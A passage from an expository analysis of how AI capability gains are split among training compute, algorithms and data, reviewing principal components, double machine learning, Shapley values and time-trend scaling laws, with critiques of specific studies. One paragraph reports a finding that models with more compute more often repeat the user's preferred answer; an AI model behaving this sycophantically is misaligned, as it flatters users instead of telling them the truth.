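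The component predicts better than compute because it already contains the effects of algorithms, data and anything else that raised the benchmark scores, but this is a drawback for attribution. Ruan and colleagues can express a model's capability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. Dividing that figure by the model's actual compute gives its overall efficiency relative to Llama 2, but doesn't show how much of the advantage came from better data and how much from better algorithms. If the actual compute is unknown, the overall efficiency can't be calculated either.

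In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from capability. They built a capability component from 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and it captured 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models. They then calculated each safety benchmark's rank correlation with this component, and its correlation with training compute for the 21 chat models whose compute they could estimate.

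| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability component | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral norms) | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench (helpfulness in conversation) | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| CrowS-Pairs (social stereotypes) | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Sycophancy (not just repeating the user's view) | −66.8% | −66.8% |

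A high correlation is good evidence that a benchmark ranks models much as ordinary capability tests do, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether benchmarks do this, because they worried that developers could present general improvements as progress on safety.

They go further and write that "compute alone accounts for strong correlations in many cases". The table does not establish this, because the chat models with the most compute may also have had better data and more careful tuning, which could have raised their ETHICS scores. The differences between the two columns are also too small to show whether a benchmark correlates more strongly with compute or with capability, since with 21 models, a correlation of 82% has a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 92%.

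The sycophancy result has the same ambiguity. Models with more compute were more likely to repeat the user's preferred answer, but that could be a side effect of tuning on human approval. Ren and colleagues found a very similar trend in base models, which makes tuning a less likely explanation. Differences in training data could still explain the trend.

### What the component stands for

The first component is the direction in which a given set of models differs most. In a set trained with one recipe at many sizes, it will mostly reflect size. If the models had equal compute but came from different years, it would reflect better algorithms and data. Two studies from 2026 show how the apparent meaning of the component can change with the sample.

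Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. He used factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation peculiar to each. One general factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor (R² = 0.47), and Kearns concludes that it is best explained as a proxy for model size. He makes the same criticism of the first component used by Ruan and colleagues.

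The factor seems to be only partly a proxy for size, which explains less than half of its variation (R² = 0.47). When Kearns removed the part of each task score that parameter count could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, and the variance of the largest component fell by about a fifth. He also says that his data do not support a causal claim.

For leading models, whose parameter counts are mostly secret, the general factor instead seems to track release date. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks, using scores collected in July 2026. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half the variation in its scores. After Zhu removed the linear effect of date from every benchmark, the factor's share fell to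 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop of 14.9 percentage points runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the sample is too small to show whether date had any effect on the share.

Kearns's adjustment in effect removes size first, and Zhu's removes date first. In each case, removing the driver also removes all the variation it shares with the other drivers. Zhu acknowledges that the part associated with date includes real improvement, because later models have newer data, algorithms and tuning.

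Zhu also adjusted for compute, using 58 models with known compute. Removing date alone lowered the factor's share by 16.5 points, while removing date and compute together lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests that the two predictors split their shared variance, but that cannot be the whole explanation. A regression on both removes at least as much variance from each benchmark as a regression on date alone, however the effect is divided between the two coefficients. More likely, the joint adjustment also removed variance from the smaller factors, which would raise the first factor's share of the remaining variance.

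From this comparison, Zhu infers that compute adds little once date is adjusted for, and that date has taken over the role of scale. This inference depends on adjusting for date first. Adjusting for compute alone might have removed just as much, and date might then have seemed to add little.

Other recent studies confirm that the first component is large, but its size depends on the benchmarks as well as the models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. Those five include HumanEval, a programming test, but not MMLU-Pro, which had a correlation of only 0.04 with HumanEval in the same study.

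The smaller components are no easier to interpret as causes. Ho and colleagues describe an analysis by Burnham in which the second component was "Claudiness", meaning strong coding but weak vision and mathematics, a combination common in Anthropic's Claude models. The name identifies a developer whose models have this profile, but not the data or training choices that produced it.

### Double machine learning

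The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem is about straight-line regressions. If compute grew in bursts, or capability rose faster in some years than in others, subtracting a straight line leaves part of the time trend in the residuals. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, replace the straight lines with flexible prediction methods such as random forests, which average many decision trees, or neural networks. Their leading example has two equations. Applied to compute, they are

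score = θ × log compute + g(X) + U

log compute = m(X) + V

X is a set of controls, such as release date and developer. The functions g and m can have almost any shape. U and V are the parts that the controls cannot predict, and θ is the effect of compute that the analyst wants to estimate.

The procedure, which they call double machine learning because it involves two prediction problems, works as follows:

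1. Divide the models at random into, say, five groups, and set one group aside.
2. Using the other four groups, train one predictor of the score from the controls and another of log compute from the controls.
3. For each model in the group set aside, subtract both predictions from the actual values. This gives a score residual and a compute residual.
4. Repeat until each group has been set aside once.
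5. Regress the score residuals on the compute residuals. The slope is the estimate of θ.

The last step is the familiar regression on a residual. Cross-fitting rotates the groups because flexible methods can partly memorise the models they learn from. If a predictor memorised a model's score, the residual would be too small and would omit some of the effect of compute. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated a predictor that overfits in this way and found a marked bias when they used the same data for both stages. Splitting the sample removed the bias. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) likewise reports that inference without cross-fitting was often unreliable.

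Flexible methods smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise, so they make systematic errors. Predicting the score as well as the driver, which was optional in the linear case, protects against the bias these errors cause. When the analyst residualises both variables, the bias depends on the product of the errors in the two predictions, which is much smaller than either error if both are small.

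The estimate has a causal meaning only if, among models with the same controls, differences in compute are unrelated to any other cause of the score. Compute must also vary among those models. If the controls predict it almost perfectly, V is close to zero and the final regression has too little variation to estimate θ precisely. The equations above also assume that θ is the same for every model, which would be false if newer algorithms made better use of large amounts of compute.

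### A few dozen frontier models

The 30 models of the running example are a convenient test because their true equation is known. With release date as the only control, V is the same as u. The standard error of θ would therefore be 0.09 even with perfect predictions of score and compute from date, no better than with ordinary least squares. Adding the developer or the type of chip as a control would help to rule out other explanations, but it would also reduce the remaining variation in compute.

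In practice the predictions would be far from perfect, since each predictor would be trained on only 24 models. A random forest predicts by averaging values from the models it was trained on, so it tends to predict too little compute and too low a score for the newest models. Both residuals are then positive for those models, and the final regression counts this leftover time trend as an effect of compute. If both predictors make the trend 10% too flat, the estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.64, and if they make it 20% too flat, it rises to 0.71. The product of these two small errors matters because the true residual variation in compute is also small.

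The models are not independent observations either. Members of a family share data and methods, and two configurations of one model share a training run. Zhu's 96 configurations, for example, came from 89 distinct models. If a random split puts closely related models in both the fitting and held-out data, a flexible predictor's held-out predictions can partly reflect what it learned from those related models. Keeping related models on the same side of the split avoids this but leaves fewer independent groups, perhaps not many more than the number of frontier developers.

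The assumption about unmeasured causes is harder to meet than any of these, because a developer that can afford unusually large amounts of compute for the date may also have spent more than its rivals on data. In the running example, a typical model is 0.31 standard deviations above or below the compute trend. If models that far above the trend also score 0.05 higher because of better data, the estimate of θ rises by 0.05/0.31, or 0.16, to 0.76. If compute varied independently of date, typical deviations would be about three times larger, and the same difference in data would add only 0.05 to the estimate.

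A sample of several hundred models, such as the one Mertens and colleagues used, would allow much better predictions and a smaller standard error, but it would not remove this bias. An analyst could remove the bias only by adding a control for data quality, which most datasets lack.

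## Sharing explained variation among drivers with Shapley values

The Shapley method averages the results from every possible order of the drivers, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for game theory, to divide what a group earns among its members. In a regression, it divides R², the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains, among the drivers. Lindeman and colleagues in effect proposed Shapley shares for regression in 1980, according to *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026).

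### Averaging over the orders

In the running example, compute explains 96.0% of the variance in the score if it enters the regression first and 3.5% if it enters after date. Its Shapley share is the average of the two, 49.8%. Date explains 94.1% if it enters first and 1.6% if it enters after compute, so its share is 47.8%. The shares add up to 97.6%, the R² of the full regression.

With p drivers, the share of driver j is

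φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ R²(S and j) − R²(S) ]

in the notation of *qshap* (2026). The sum runs over every set S of drivers that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of drivers in the set. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the drivers in S come before j. With three drivers, there are six orders. Driver j comes first in a third of them, last in another third, and directly after each of the other two drivers in a sixth.

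When drivers are uncorrelated, the order in which they are added to the model doesn't change how much variance each one explains, and R² is the sum of their separate contributions. *Functional relevance based on the continuous Shapley value* (2024) presents the Shapley value as a way to divide R² when drivers are correlated. With two drivers, the Shapley value splits the overlap equally. Here the overlap is 92.5% of the variance, so each driver gets about 46.3%, plus the 3.5% or 1.6% that it alone explains.

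### The equal split is a convention

Shapley values split the overlap equally whatever the true coefficients are. If compute had a coefficient of 1 and date had no effect, the Shapley shares would still be about 54% for compute and 44% for date, because date predicts compute.

The shares are also misleadingly stable. In samples of 30 models, the chance variation in each share is only about one percentage point, while the coefficient of compute has a standard error of 0.09. *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (2020) describes how to calculate intervals for the shares. These intervals cover only sampling error, so a narrow interval around 49.8% is not evidence that compute caused half of the variation.

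*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) raises two objections to using Shapley values for this purpose. First, the method relies on regressions that leave out some of the drivers, and it is unclear why these should matter. In the running example, half of the weight in compute's share comes from the regression on compute alone, whose coefficient of 0.98 is badly biased. Second, the method gives perfectly correlated predictors equal shares, even though nobody can estimate their importance separately and a valid confidence interval for any one of them would be infinitely wide.

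The shares also depend on how many columns the analyst puts in the dataset. Suppose the analyst adds a second variable that rises exactly in step with the release date, such as the age of the field in months. Every prediction stays the same, but compute then enters first in a third of the orders, and its share falls from 49.8% to 34.4%. Treating related variables as a single group prevents this, but the analyst has to decide which variables belong together.

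*Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) warns that the ranking of predictors might change if the shared variance could be assigned to the right ones. Assigning it correctly requires evidence from outside the regression.

### Differences among 809 models

The most detailed use of the method on language models is the study of 809 models by Mertens and colleagues. Most of the scores come from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which covered models with downloadable weights. The team added closed models from other sources and corrected the MMLU-Pro scores for random guessing. Their equation is

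log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The period and developer effects are fixed effects, meaning each group has its own intercept. The three periods run from October 2022 to September 2023, September 2023 to June 2024, and June 2024 to March 2025. Ten well-known developers each have their own intercept, and the others are divided into three groups by the average compute of their models.

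Mertens and colleagues interpret the period effects as algorithmic progress shared by the whole field, and the developer effects as a company's "secret sauce". They convert both into compute with the formula

compute factor = 10^(effect / 0.789)

The effect for the last period is 0.692 relative to the first, which gives a factor of 7.5. DeepSeek's models are an estimated 2.3 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, and Microsoft's about 60 times. Models from the same developer also differ greatly. After adjustment for period, the model at the 90th percentile of efficiency is 41 times as compute-efficient as the one at the 10th percentile.

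In the Shapley decomposition, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in log-odds across all 809 models. The period and developer effects together account for about 21%, and 47% remains unexplained. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share is 45%. Splitting these 122 into a smaller and a larger half by training compute gives four samples in total. Across the four, shared progress accounts for 3–10% of the variation, developer effects for 14–34% and the residual for 32–47%.

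Part of the large residual comes from fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Anyone could upload such a version to the leaderboard, and 770 of the leaderboard models derive from 211 base models. When a version has no token count of its own, Mertens and colleagues use its base model's. Two such versions of one base model then have the same recorded compute, so compute cannot explain any difference between their scores. With one entry per base model, compute's share would probably be higher.

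### Variation, change and level

To estimate how much each driver contributed to improvement over time, an analyst can divide the predicted change between two models or dates among the drivers. Shares of variation do not show this. If compute and date both rise by one standard deviation in the running example, compute contributes 0.6 and date 0.4. This split matches the true coefficients, unlike the Shapley shares of R², but it is only as precise as the coefficient estimates.

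The order in which effects are added makes no difference in log-odds, where the effects add up, but it does on a percentage scale. Suppose a model scores 50%, more compute adds 2 to its log-odds, and better algorithms add 1. Adding compute first raises the score by 38 points, and algorithms then add 7. In the other order, algorithms add 23 points and compute adds 22. The Shapley values are the averages over both orders, 30 points for compute and 15 for algorithms. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values in a similar way in their 2024 study, which the next section describes.

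Mertens and colleagues work in log-odds, so they don't need averaging for this step. They apply it to the improvement in the best model and to the falling size of the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15%.

| Contribution in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
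| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model-specific | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%. For the small models, shared progress and developer effects offset the 50-fold cut in compute, or about 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

The paper's headline result, that scale explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, uses a different measure. It is scale's share of a top model's performance level, which is the sum of all estimated contributions to that model's performance. This share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

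Calculating compute's share of a level requires choosing a starting point, because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero. Both percentages match the published coefficients if the starting point is a model trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is tiny by modern standards. A starting point of 10²² FLOP would give about 52% for Llama 2 70B and 81% for GPT-4.5. Compute's share is higher for GPT-4.5 in both cases, but its size depends on the starting point. The contributions to change in the table are unaffected because the starting point cancels out.

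The 32% and the 80–90% are compatible. The first applies to differences among hundreds of models, many of them small and similar in compute, and the second to how two models with exceptional amounts of compute reached their scores.

The same distinction explains why shared progress accounts for so little variation even though it is equivalent to 7.5 times more compute. A model at the 95th percentile of training compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th, a difference worth about 2.5 in log-odds. Shared progress over the whole study was worth only 0.7, and it was the same for all models from the same period. If two thirds of the models had this gain and one third did not, its variance would be about 0.11, compared with roughly 0.56 for compute.

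### Where the 5,000-fold growth comes from

The result for the best model depends heavily on the estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues put it at 10^27.6 FLOP, about 5,000 times their figure of 10^23.9 FLOP for Llama 2 70B. The Llama figure follows from numbers that Meta published, but OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's size or training data.

For leading closed models, the team relied on *Models Table*, a public list of estimates kept by the consultant Alan D. Thompson (not the paper's co-author Neil Thompson). Alan Thompson (2026) says he uses benchmark results, including MMLU-Pro, to help estimate a model's size. This makes the regression partly circular, because a high MMLU-Pro score can raise the compute estimate that the regression then uses to explain that score.

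Other estimates for GPT-4.5 are much lower. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, about a sixtieth of the paper's figure, and marks it as low-precision. In a later analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would have performed between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Interconnects newsletter article *GPT-4.5* reports estimates of about ten times GPT-4's compute, or roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though these are not based on published figures either.

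The paper's compute figure for GPT-4.5 also looks too high for the hardware. An Epoch AI researcher estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, and the paper's figure is four times as much compute.

If GPT-4.5 used 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, frontier compute grew about 260-fold instead of 5,000-fold. At the published coefficient, compute then contributes 1.9 of the 2.5 log-odds, or about three quarters, and the model-specific term shrinks from −1.3 to −0.3. Mertens and colleagues interpret the −1.3 as a sign that GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently by OpenAI's standards, but an overestimate of its compute would produce the same result. Refitting the regression with lower compute estimates for the closed models would also change the coefficient, probably upwards, so three quarters is only a rough estimate.

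Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models from Thompson's list. The best model is then DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2%, and compute contributes 1.5. Its score is 1.8 log-odds above that of Llama 2 70B, so compute would explain about four fifths of the rise. (The paper gives a total of 2.5, apparently carried over from the GPT-4.5 comparison, and its printed contributions add up to only 1.2.)

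This check also has a problem, because its compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 is too high. The paper gives 10^25.8 FLOP, which is 6 × total parameters × tokens for 685 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so training takes far less compute than this. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP does not include DeepSeek-V3. If its compute was below that threshold, compute contributed less than 0.9 of the 1.8.

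Compute still makes a large contribution under all of these estimates, but it can account for the entire rise at the frontier only under the highest one.

### Periods, developers and choice of sample

A period of nine months to a year is long in this field. If models improved within each period while their compute also grew, the analysis would attribute some of the shared progress to compute. Mertens and colleagues tested this with quarterly effects and again with a smooth monthly trend. The Shapley shares hardly changed, so the coarse periods are probably not a serious weakness.

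The estimate of 7.5 for shared progress is much less stable. Applying the same formula to the coefficients for the paper's other samples gives very different factors.

| Sample | Models | Effect of ten times more compute | Effect of last period | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2 |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7 |
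| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51 |

The factor depends on the ratio of two uncertain coefficients, and collinearity makes that ratio especially unreliable. For major developers as a whole, the period effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Among their larger models, the period effect is larger and the compute coefficient is smaller, and both differences raise the factor. At that smaller coefficient, the paper's 5,000-fold growth in frontier compute would add only 1.7 log-odds, about two thirds of the rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5.

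In the full sample, all of the shared gain appears by the second period. The effect is 0.702 for October 2023 to June 2024 and 0.692 for the period after it. Algorithms may have kept improving after mid-2024, though. The leaderboard dated models by their upload date, so a fine-tuned version of an old base model could count as a new release and pull down the average for later periods.

Mertens and colleagues define developer effects to include high-quality datasets and teacher models (larger models whose outputs help to train smaller ones), as well as secret techniques. A developer that trains on unusually good data will therefore appear to have an efficient method. If its data improves over time, the developer's fixed effect captures only the average, and the rest goes into the residuals of individual models.

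Errors in the compute estimates can also distort the developer effects. If the estimates are ten times too high for all of one company's models, the company will look ten times less efficient than it is. The estimated effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose models are mostly closed, are positive but too imprecise to distinguish these companies from small developers, so they provide little evidence on whether these companies have proprietary methods that make them more efficient.

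Mertens and colleagues also got similar results with other curves for the relation between compute and score, and with other lists of major developers. They then let the effect of compute differ between periods, because newer algorithms might make better use of large training runs. The effect of ten times more compute rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last. This increase of 0.16 is not statistically significant, but its standard error is 0.19, so the data are compatible with both no change and an increase of more than half.

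Finally, they repeated the study with 785 models on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Compute was again the largest component of the top models' level, although its share fell slightly, from 75% to 73%, instead of rising as before. Shared progress had the same effect as using 11 times more compute, and the efficiency gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. The team suggests that some developers targeted mathematics. The replication confirms the broad pattern on another kind of task, but it shares most of its models and compute estimates with the original, so it cannot correct errors in those estimates.

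### Reasoning models

The data end in March 2025, early in the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Mertens and colleagues left out the ten reasoning models in their data, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. Adding them back did not change the Shapley shares of variation. Progress at the frontier then appeared less dependent on scale, though compute remained the largest contributor.

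A decomposition of OpenAI's next step would look very different. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with less training compute. Compute's contribution to that improvement would be negative, so methods and data would have to account for more than 100% of it.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques for training reasoning models gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, the part used for learning to predict text. At the MMLU-Pro coefficient, a tenfold reduction corresponds to a gain of 0.79 in log-odds, slightly more than all the shared progress that Mertens and colleagues found over two and a half years. The techniques also meant that the best models no longer had to come from the largest training runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading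 models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute of the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it could apply the new techniques at scale, which would make compute's contribution positive again.

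## Scaling laws with a time trend for algorithmic progress

Mertens and colleagues estimated shared progress as a rise in scores between periods, then converted it into compute. A scaling law with a time trend includes that conversion in the equation itself. The equation describes how loss depends on model size and data, and each passing year is modelled as if it increased both. The yearly effect is again a residual, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that capital and labour do not explain.

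### Putting the calendar year into the loss law

The method starts from the loss law for a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Suppose that a model built t years after some base year performs as well as a larger model would have done in the base year. The size of that larger model is the newer model's effective parameter count. Effective data is the same idea applied to tokens. If both grow exponentially, then

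N_eff = N × e^(g_N·t) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D·t)

where g_N and g_D are constant growth rates. Putting these in place of N and D gives the augmented scaling law:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a_N·t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−a_D·t)

with a_N = α × g_N and a_D = β × g_D. Even if nobody built larger models, the second and third terms would now shrink by a fixed percentage each year. The analyst fits all the constants at once to a list of models with known loss, size, data and publication date, and recovers the growth rates by dividing each yearly term by its exponent.

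Because training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D when N and D stay fixed. Its doubling time is

T = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

This is also the time in which the compute needed for a given loss halves.

The equation includes a model's date but not its developer, so it assumes that every laboratory has the same algorithmic quality at any given time. Ho, who has used this approach himself, acknowledges in his essay for Epoch AI that this is "clearly false". He cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower as a result. The equation also assumes that progress saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats as refuted.

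Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, first used a model of this type for programs that classify photographs. They extended an existing dataset of 124 such programs and related accuracy to compute, the number of training images and the year. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Nearly all the progress was in the use of compute, with no discernible improvement in the use of data.

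Their dataset was too small to determine all the constants. When they fitted the equation to simulated datasets without further constraints, about 5% of the fits gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. So they gave each coefficient a prior centred on zero, which works like the penalty in ridge regression. These priors are fairly loose, but they may still partly determine the split between compute, data and time.

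### Two hundred and thirty-one language models

Ho and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2024. They collected results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves, using three standard collections of text: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. The 231 models with enough information date from 2012 to 2023 and span more than eight orders of magnitude in compute. To keep a few papers from dominating, the main analysis uses at most three models from each, which removes about 50 more.

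The team compared about 90 versions of the equation. They fitted each version to all the models but one, predicted the loss of the omitted model, and repeated this for every model. Their preferred version has separate values of A and B for each text collection, but the same exponents and yearly terms for all of them. It omits E, which the data determine poorly. Its predictions explain about 91% of the variance in the omitted models' losses.

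This version gives a halving time of 8.4 months for the compute needed to reach a given loss, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Later writers usually round the central figure to threefold. Pooling the ten best versions gives a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Allowing for vocabulary size, which affects how a model divides text into tokens, made little difference, giving a halving time of 8.0 months. Ho and colleagues also tested whether the rate of progress changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020, using one cutoff at a time. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. The method has too little statistical power to rule out smaller changes.

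Three of the versions treated the scaling exponents differently from the preferred one, and two of these let the exponents change over time, so that newer algorithms could gain more from each increase in scale. These versions predicted held-out models almost as well as the preferred one, so predictive accuracy did not show which form the progress took. An equation with changing exponents can fit the same history as one with fixed exponents but imply a different outcome if compute stopped growing.

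Some of the measured trend may come from longer contexts rather than more efficient training. Newer models can usually take more preceding text into account when they predict a token, which lowers their loss. Ho and colleagues roughly estimated that longer contexts could have reduced loss each year by 10–60% as much as the whole algorithmic trend did. They regard handling long contexts as partly an algorithmic achievement, but the equation does not separate its effect from the rest of the trend.

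### Collinearity between the yearly terms

The preferred version determines the overall rate of progress much better than it determines whether models used their parameters or their data more efficiently.

| Constant | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly term for parameters (a_N) | 0.004 | −0.058 to 0.032 |
| Yearly term for data (a_D) | 0.036 | −0.002 to 0.080 |
| Exponent for parameters (α) | 0.068 | 0.045 to 0.127 |
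| Exponent for data (β) | 0.040 | 0.023 to 0.062 |

The intervals for both yearly terms include zero, so neither term is statistically significant. Dividing the terms by their exponents gives g_N = 0.004/0.068 = 0.06 and g_D = 0.036/0.040 = 0.90. If these estimates are right, effective parameters grew by only 6% a year, while effective data grew about 2.5-fold a year. The two rates sum to 0.96, which gives a halving time of 8.7 months, close to the published median of 8.4.

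Ho and colleagues measured the uncertainty by refitting the equation to many bootstrap samples, each drawn at random with replacement from the models in the dataset. Samples with a high value for one yearly term tended to have a low value for the other, because both terms make loss fall with time and the equation fits about equally well if one is higher and the other lower. The sum of the two terms was positive in 95.2% of the samples.

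This negative correlation makes the sum of g_N and g_D far more certain than either term. If the errors in the two terms were independent, the published standard errors would give the sum an interval of roughly −0.3 to 2.2, which includes zero, or no progress. The interval that Ho and colleagues report for the halving time corresponds to a sum between 0.58 and 1.85.

The estimates do not show that progress came mainly from better use of data. Ho writes in a note to his essay that with small changes to the fitting procedure, most of the estimated gain sometimes came from parameters instead, while the total changed much less.

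A second collinearity, between time and scale, affects the total as well. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that algorithmic improvements and scaling "have historically been introduced concurrently", which makes their contributions hard to separate. The interval for the total accounts for this if the equation is right, but it doesn't account for the possibility that progress took a different form or differed between laboratories.

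The published interval was also too narrow. According to Epoch AI's essay, Whitfill found a bug in the code that did not change the numbers very much. The essay keeps the central estimate of threefold a year but, using updated data, gives a wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, or a halving time of about 2 to 20 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the original range, attributing 2-fold to 6-fold a year to a 2024 study.

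### Dividing the gain between scaling and algorithms

Ho and colleagues extend the trend over 2014–2023 and calculate that better algorithms had the same effect as about 22,000 times more compute. Actual compute grew roughly a million-fold, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, actual compute accounts for 58% of this growth. The factor of 22,000 comes from the pooled versions. Halving the required compute every 8.4 months for nine years would give a factor of only about 7,400 and raise compute's share to 61%, so a threefold difference in the algorithmic factor hardly affects the split.

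The extrapolation is less secure, because no pair of models in the dataset shows a saving of even 10,000-fold. Observing one would require training an early design with an enormous amount of compute. Ho and colleagues also warn that some old innovations may have stopped helping at larger scales, while recent ones may do little for small models.

For a second split, they calculated Shapley values for the fall in perplexity (e^L) between pairs of models. Scaling combines the contributions of larger models and more data, and algorithms combine the two kinds of efficiency. The table shows four of the 12 pairs. RNNs and LSTMs are older designs that read text one token at a time, and the transformer replaced them.

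| Earlier and later model | Scaling | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) and LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| RNN (2012) and GPT-3 (2021) | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) and GPT-3 (2021) | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

The first and last rows, when rounded, give the study's headline result that scaling contributed 60–95% of the gains and algorithms 5–40%. These ranges show how the split varies between pairs of models. They are not confidence intervals and do not include the uncertainty in the fitted constants.

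The share of progress attributed to algorithms depends heavily on which pair of models is compared. GPT-2 was much larger than the 2018 transformer but came only a year later, which left little time for a yearly trend to contribute. The falling share for algorithms in the later pairs is therefore not evidence that innovation slowed. Ho and colleagues think it more likely fell because developers began to increase compute faster.

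Ho and colleagues also estimate the contribution of the transformer itself, assuming that it lowers the reducible part of the loss by a constant percentage, which they estimate at 4.6%. Because loss falls very slowly as compute grows, this small reduction is equivalent to about 7.2 times more compute, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That would be about a fifth of all the algorithmic gains over nine years on a logarithmic scale. When they estimated the trend from non-transformer models alone, the halving time was 8.8 months, with an interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so the data were too sparse to show whether there had been any progress without the transformer.

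### From loss to a capability index

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues replaced loss with a capability score estimated from 38 benchmarks, which let them include models up to GPT-5. Their equation is

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the effect of compute and b is a model's algorithmic quality. They first estimated k within three families of Llama models, as described earlier, and obtained an average of 0.168. They then subtracted k × ln(compute) from each model's capability to find b. Among the models that set new capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given capability is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold.

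Unlike the augmented scaling law, this method does not need to assume a constant yearly trend. But it applies a slope from 12 Llama models to every other developer's models, and uncertainty about that slope accounts for much of the range in its estimates, from 1-fold to 50-fold a year.

The same figures give a rough split of the capability trend. The highest capability score rose by 0.55 units a year, and algorithms added about 0.3 units of this at fixed compute, a little over half. If the slopes of the individual families are used instead, the share ranges from 47% to 73%. The rate estimates vary fivefold across the same slopes, because a lower k both raises the yearly gain in b and increases the compute needed to match that gain.

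The estimate also depends on which models are used. The main analysis leaves out models known to be distilled, which learn partly from the outputs of a larger model. Including them, and adding the Qwen 2.5 family to the estimate of k, gives about 5-fold a year. Following the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gives 9-fold a year.

### Tracking the least compute for a fixed score

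A simpler method tracks the compute needed to reach a fixed score, so it needs no equation for the effect of compute. The analyst picks a score, finds the first model to reach it, and then finds each later model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute against release date gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed.

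In 2020, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed for an image classifier to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu object that this result depends heavily on the choice of accuracy threshold. Older designs can reach a low threshold with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to save little, but they might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a high one. Moving the threshold could change Hernandez and Brown's estimate by about a factor of ten.

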